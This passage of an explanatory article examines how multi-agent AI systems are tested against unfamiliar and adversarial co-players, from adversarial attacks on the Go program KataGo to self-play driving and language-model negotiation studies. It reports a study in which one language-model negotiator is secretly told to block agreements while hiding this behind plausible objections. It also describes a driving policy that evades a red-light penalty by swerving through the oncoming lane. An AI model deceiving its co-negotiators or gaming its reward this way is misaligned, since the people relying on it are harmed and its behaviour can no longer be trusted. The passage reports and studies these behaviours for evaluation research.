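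The results also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Other researchers had argued that such cycles become less common in real games as players get stronger. A perfect player couldn't be part of a cycle, because nobody beats it on average, but KataGo, though superhuman, is still far from perfect.

### Held-out populations

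An agent that will mostly meet ordinary co-players also needs to be tested with them. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, provides such tests for many kinds of games. The team trained a background population of agents for each game and froze them. Developers train their own agents on the game without access to this population, then test them in scenarios that mix the two groups. The new agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The second version of Melting Pot has more than 50 games and over 250 scenarios.

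One of the games is rock-paper-scissors on a grid, where players collect items before they meet and can watch what others collect. An agent trained only against copies of itself may do badly against a player who always collects rocks. The score is the average payoff of the tested agents. The background agents are public, so developers can train against them, but any agents used this way are no longer held out.

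When there is no ready-made population, researchers often test agents from separate training runs with one another. They record the results in a cross-play matrix, where the cell in row i and column j holds the payoff of the agent from run i when it plays with the agent from run j. The diagonal cells show how well agents do with partners from their own run, and the other cells show how well they do with partners from other runs.

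Suppose four runs of the matching game produce three agents that play a and one that plays b. Every diagonal entry is 1. When paired with agents from other runs, the agents that play a average 2/3, while the agent that plays b gets 0. The b player ranks last only because fewer runs happened to learn b. With three b players and one a player, the ranking would reverse.

The robot experiment is a more realistic case. The table shows how often three versions of the runner won. The retrained version had practised against both the adversary and the ordinary blocker.

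| Runner | Against ordinary blocker | Against first adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 14% |
| Retrained | 43% | about 90% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

If a share q of the test opponents are adversaries, the average win rate is 53 − 39q percent for the original runner, 43 + 47q percent for the retrained one and 22 + 77q percent for the masked one. The original runner ranks first when q is below about 12%, the retrained one when q is between about 12% and 70%, and the masked one when q is above 70%. A tester can therefore make any of the three rank first by choosing the mix of opponents. The ranking could change again if the test included the adversary that Gleave and colleagues later trained against the retrained runner.

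David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018 to take the opponents' weights from an equilibrium of the game defined by the table, so that adding copies of an opponent doesn't change the result. Here the equilibrium gives adversaries 12% of the weight, and the original and retrained runners tie at about 48%. This avoids choosing the weights arbitrarily, but the result still depends on which opponents are in the table.

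### What a sample of opponents can establish

If testers draw opponents at random from a population, they can calculate how far the results apply to the rest of it. Let payoffs run from 0 to 1, and let n be the number of opponents. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|sample average − population average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

With n = 100, the right-hand side is 5% when t = 0.136, so the tester knows the population average to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence. This margin holds for any distribution of payoffs. If the payoffs vary little between opponents, the real margin is smaller.

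If a share p of the population can beat the agent, the chance that 100 random opponents include none that can beat it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0295. So after 100 matches without a loss, up to about 3% of the population may still be able to beat the agent, at 95% confidence.

| Opponents sampled | Margin on the average | Largest share that may still win after no losses |
|---|---|---|
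| 10 | ±0.43 | 26% |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that an opponent who can beat the agent does so every time. If such opponents win only half their games and each plays once, the shares double. Playing more games against the same opponents doesn't make up for having few of them. Even if ten opponents play a hundred games each, a quarter of the population could have a trait that none of the ten has.

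The calculations also assume that the designer fixed the agent before seeing the results. If a designer tests 20 agents on the same 100 opponents and picks the best, the margin has to cover all 20 and rises to about ±0.18. If the designer retrains the agent to fix the losses, the next test needs new opponents.

Neither result holds if the agent meets a different population in use. Suppose an agent averages 0.9 in the test, but a tenth of its opponents in use are of a new kind against which it always scores 0. Its average falls to 0.81, and testing against more opponents from the old population would not have revealed this. The drop is much larger if opponents choose their policies after studying the agent. Against the simulated runner, a sample of 100 randomly moving opponents could easily have contained no winner, while the trained adversary won 86% of the time.

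Testing can also change the population of opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its cyclic weakness. After they published their method, other people learned it and used it to beat several top Go programs.

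## Safety in vehicles, negotiation and other deployed agents

Once deployed, an agent meets opponents that its testers did not choose. A self-driving car has to deal with whoever else is on the road, and a program that buys goods online has to deal with whichever sellers reply. People can also study a public agent and adapt to it, as they did with KataGo, so a low failure rate in earlier tests may not last.

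Using many copies of one agent adds to the danger. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical vehicles, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so that an average of 10 fail per day. If the failures are independent, the daily number is usually close to 10 and almost never above 20. If they all come from one shared weakness, all 1,000 vehicles fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

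A guaranteed minimum payoff limits the damage that any co-player policy in the set S can cause. The designer must specify the policies in S, but not how likely each one is. However, a car that stays parked also has a good guaranteed minimum, and in the vehicle-and-pedestrian game, nobody moved when both sides were fully cautious. The agent therefore needs a useful payoff with ordinary co-players as well as a tolerable one with the worst.

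### What a safety guarantee has to cover

A guarantee about a mathematical game protects people only as far as the game matches the world. For example, the payoffs have to include harm to people outside the interaction. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries whose language-model negotiators make deals about tariffs and market shares. When an importer grants one supplier a larger share, the simulator shrinks the other suppliers' shares in proportion. If three suppliers hold 10%, 54% and 36% of a market, a deal that raises the first to 30% lowers the others to 42% and 28%. A guarantee for the two countries that made the deal can hold even though the other two suppliers lose market share.

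Payoffs can also leave out harm by accident. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars in a simulator where a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters a junction. A car loses reward for crossing the line while it is red. They then reviewed 110 traffic-light violations that their policy committed in a different simulator. In about 16%, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Under a guarantee based on the training payoff, this would count as obeying the light.

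The set of possible actions has to include what other agents can actually do. In the same training simulator, pedestrians cross the road along precomputed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere. A minimum payoff calculated in that simulator would not apply to a pedestrian who sees the car, hesitates and turns back.

Defenses that work against each co-player separately may not work against several who act together. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate over a project. A deal passed if four of the five accepted it, so one saboteur couldn't block a deal that the other four wanted, but two could block every deal.

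An agent with a limit on its expected loss per encounter also needs a limit on its total loss, such as Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule that an agent may risk only its past gains. If many copies of the agent are deployed, the designer has to set one limit for all of them together, because 1,000 copies that may each lose $100 can lose $100,000 to one person who learns how to exploit them.

### Self-play driving among strangers

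Driving tests whether an agent trained only by self-play can handle unfamiliar drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human data. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks and outperformed earlier methods in recorded real-world scenarios among human drivers. This is good evidence that self-play can prepare an agent for ordinary traffic it has not encountered before. However, if the other cars only replay a recording, they can't react to the policy or look for its weaknesses.

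Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow's policy drove more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road in a self-play evaluation. The two figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, which is plausible for city traffic, so they probably describe the same test. If so, the 17.5-year average was measured with the policy driving among copies of itself, not among unfamiliar drivers.

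Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. They placed 32 simulated vehicles at a time in a small area of the city's map and gave each one randomly chosen reward weights, so some drivers avoided collisions above all else while others largely ignored them. One policy controlled all the moving vehicles, but because their weights differed, self-play produced something like a population of different drivers.

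They then tested the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator with different roads and traffic that the policy had not trained with. The table compares Gigaflow with one of their two networks, a transformer. The transformer completed more of each route and hit fewer vehicles than the other network, but the other network had a higher driving score on two of the three benchmarks. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

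| CARLA benchmark | Driving score: Tartu, Gigaflow | Route completion: Tartu, Gigaflow | Vehicle collision rate: Tartu, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 29, 93 | 84%, 97% | 0.02, 0.07 |
| LAV | 17, 99 | 80%, 99% | 0.04, 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23, 92 | 67%, 99% | 0.10, 0.08 |

The Tartu policy scored far worse overall but collided with other vehicles about as often. Much of the difference comes from traffic-rule violations. About 84% of the traffic-light violations happened because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% occurred when the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In another 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

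Some failures did involve unfamiliar co-players. In some cases, the policy started to overtake while another car approached, both braked, and then neither moved. In others, stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint and the policy drove off in the wrong direction. The Tartu network had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and was trained on a single graphics processor, so its results don't show what a full-scale reproduction would achieve.

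Researchers disagree about how much self-play adds. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that reward-maximising drivers can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, so it rewards its drivers for resembling a model of human behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of human data to self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow's reliance on synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics, although Sisask and colleagues report that Gigaflow did vary its vehicles' steering and acceleration.

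*DriveZero* (2026) compared driving policies trained with and without copies of themselves on the road. All of them trained among cars that followed recordings or a simple driving rule, and the self-play versions also trained with up to ten copies. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points over six simulator tests. They had no consistent advantage over the version without copies, even though they trained for twice as many updates.

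### Language models that negotiate

A language-model agent can often describe what the other side wants without using that knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. The table shows the results of 100 trials per condition, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

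| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's fall of 0.044 could be chance, but nothing suggests that the seller gained. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the information. They mostly identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, but then often conceded without getting anything important in return.

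The final price depended much more on the first price either agent proposed than on how much each cared about price. A hostile counterparty might exploit this by opening with an extreme offer, though Cosentino and colleagues didn't test this. They tried requiring each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient.

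*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can leave out. Five models from 2025 or earlier played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, in 15,000 price negotiations. Each pairing covered 600 products, 200 of which the seller valued more than the buyer did. Any sale of those 200 products meant a loss for at least one side, and the agents were instructed not to accept a loss.

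As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in an average of 2.3% of these cases across five buyers, but in 11.5% (23 of 200) against OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Since 2.3% is exactly one fifth of 11.5%, all of its losing sales must have been to o3. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a loss in 9.5% of cases against o3 and in none against the other four buyers. A test without o3 would have found no such mistakes by either seller. o3 was only instructed to bargain well, so an adversary trained to exploit a particular seller might do more damage.

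Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, first on recorded negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Training on the recordings roughly doubled the share of the available gain that the models captured, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. After the first stage, the models captured similar shares on cheap and expensive items, including against opponents they hadn't met in training.

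Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that deals with several buyers in separate, private conversations. During training it faced three buyers and could send seven messages in all. In the test it faced five buyers, with different budgets and drawn from a more varied group of models, and could send nine messages.

| Seller | Share of available gain, per deal | Negotiations ending in a deal | Sales below cost |
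|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 73.7% | 7.5% |
| After training | 0.770 | 70.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 0.421 | 95.1% | 0.0% |

After training, the seller earned more overall than GPT-5.1 despite closing fewer deals. Training penalised sales below cost, and encouragingly, the seller still made none when the buyers changed. This does not guarantee that it never will, and a buyer who studied this seller might find a way to cause such a sale. The conversations were private, so buyers also could not agree to keep their bids low, as real buyers could.

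### A saboteur among five negotiators

Sarker and colleagues did include a hostile participant. The same five agents met in 20 negotiations, each lasting up to 15 rounds. One agent's secret goal was to prevent an agreement, and it was instructed to hide this behind plausible objections. In every negotiation, at least one possible deal satisfied all four honest agents, who had enough votes to pass it. After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores, which were their only record of earlier negotiations.

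In the main experiment, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But when the agents had scores and no instructions on how to use them, 47.0% to 64.5% of negotiations across both settings ended without a deal. These ranges cover three ways of calculating trust. The table gives the agreement rates in the setting where one honest agent was a hard bargainer and three were more flexible.

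| Information given to honest agents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Random scores, with instructions | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| Real scores, without instructions | 43.0–48.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Real scores, with instructions | 42.5–52.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

Instructions helped Grok considerably but Gemini only a little, and even in the best case almost a third of negotiations failed. Honest agents sometimes took the saboteur's rejection as proof that a deal was lost and rejected it too, which gave the saboteur the second vote needed to block it.

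The choice of model mattered even more. In the main setting, without any trust scores, the agreement rate was 41.5% for Grok and 94.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which almost never accepted a deal below its minimum. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed even more often, but partly because it accepted deals below its minimum. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok because models that nearly always agreed left little room for improvement. The experiments with one instructed saboteur also didn't test the worst case. When the researchers mixed models, saboteurs based on Grok were harder to detect than those based on Gemini, and nobody trained a saboteur to defeat a particular group.

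### Markets with manipulative sellers

Researchers could use simulated markets to test buyers against sellers who lie or manipulate. Kong and colleagues list several such markets, including Magentic Marketplace and CoffeeBench, and describe the markets' main measures as feasible transactions, bargaining behaviour, game scores, profit and market welfare. Averages of these measures could hide a dishonest seller. If 99 buyers gain $10 each and one loses $500, the average gain is still $4.90.

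The number of agreements can be just as misleading. In TradeWar, an agent prompted to reason step by step reached agreement in 75% of its negotiations but finished with an economic index of only 57.1. An agent that also learned from the results of earlier deals had an index of 68.8. An agreement can fail to produce value if the exporter lacks the capacity to deliver, or if closing one shortage worsens the trade balance.

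### Can a guarantee cover open-ended language?

The driving and negotiation results above are averages over sampled or scripted co-players. Bergemann and colleagues come closest to reporting a worst case, since their breakdown by opponent shows the worst result among five opponents. None of these studies proves a minimum payoff for a language-model agent. SRPO's guarantee doesn't provide one for its debating models either, because it applies to an equilibrium that training only approximates.

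Supporters of formal guarantees can restrict what the language model can do. Albayaydh and Zhao (*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, 2026) point out that two common standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, govern how messages travel but not whether the resulting deals are sound. They propose software that checks each message against the rules of a formal negotiation before the other side receives it. In 30 trials per condition with each of two models, structured protocols always led to agreement, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. The checks also reduced the variation in outcomes.

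Such software can provide a proven minimum payoff. If it blocks every sale at a price p below the seller's cost c, the seller earns p − c ≥ 0 on a sale and 0 otherwise, whatever the buyer writes and however the model responds. The total over any number of negotiations therefore can't fall below zero. This check would have stopped all 23 of GPT-4.1's losing sales to o3. The proof doesn't require a list of possible messages, which would be impractical because a message of 100 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

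Auction rules can protect an agent too, if it follows the right policy. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an agent that values an item at $100 and bids $100 never loses money, because it either pays at most $100 or doesn't win. If it bids $110 and the highest rival bid is $105, it wins and loses $5. Bidding the true value is also a best response to any set of rival bids. But when Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction of this family, one language model bid its true value in all 30 trials and the other did so in only one.

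Sceptics can reply that these guarantees cover only the formalised part of the interaction. The price check, for example, doesn't show that the agent bargains well, because a seller that never sells also earns at least zero. Theory also limits what rules can achieve. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, in general, no reasonable procedure for choosing among three or more options can make honesty the best policy for everybody unless one person dictates the outcome. Albayaydh and Zhao's own attempt at a three-party allocation task succeeded in only 4.2% of trials.

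In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, agents can attach a side offer to a price, and their instructions encourage them to explore bonuses and bundles, but the payoff counts only the price. A seller with a cost of $80 could accept $85 and add $20 worth of extras, and a price check would record a $5 profit on a sale that lost $15. The designer can fix this by adding the cost of extras to c. A promise of future help or the disclosure of a customer's address is harder to include, because somebody first has to recognise it in the conversation and decide how much harm it does.
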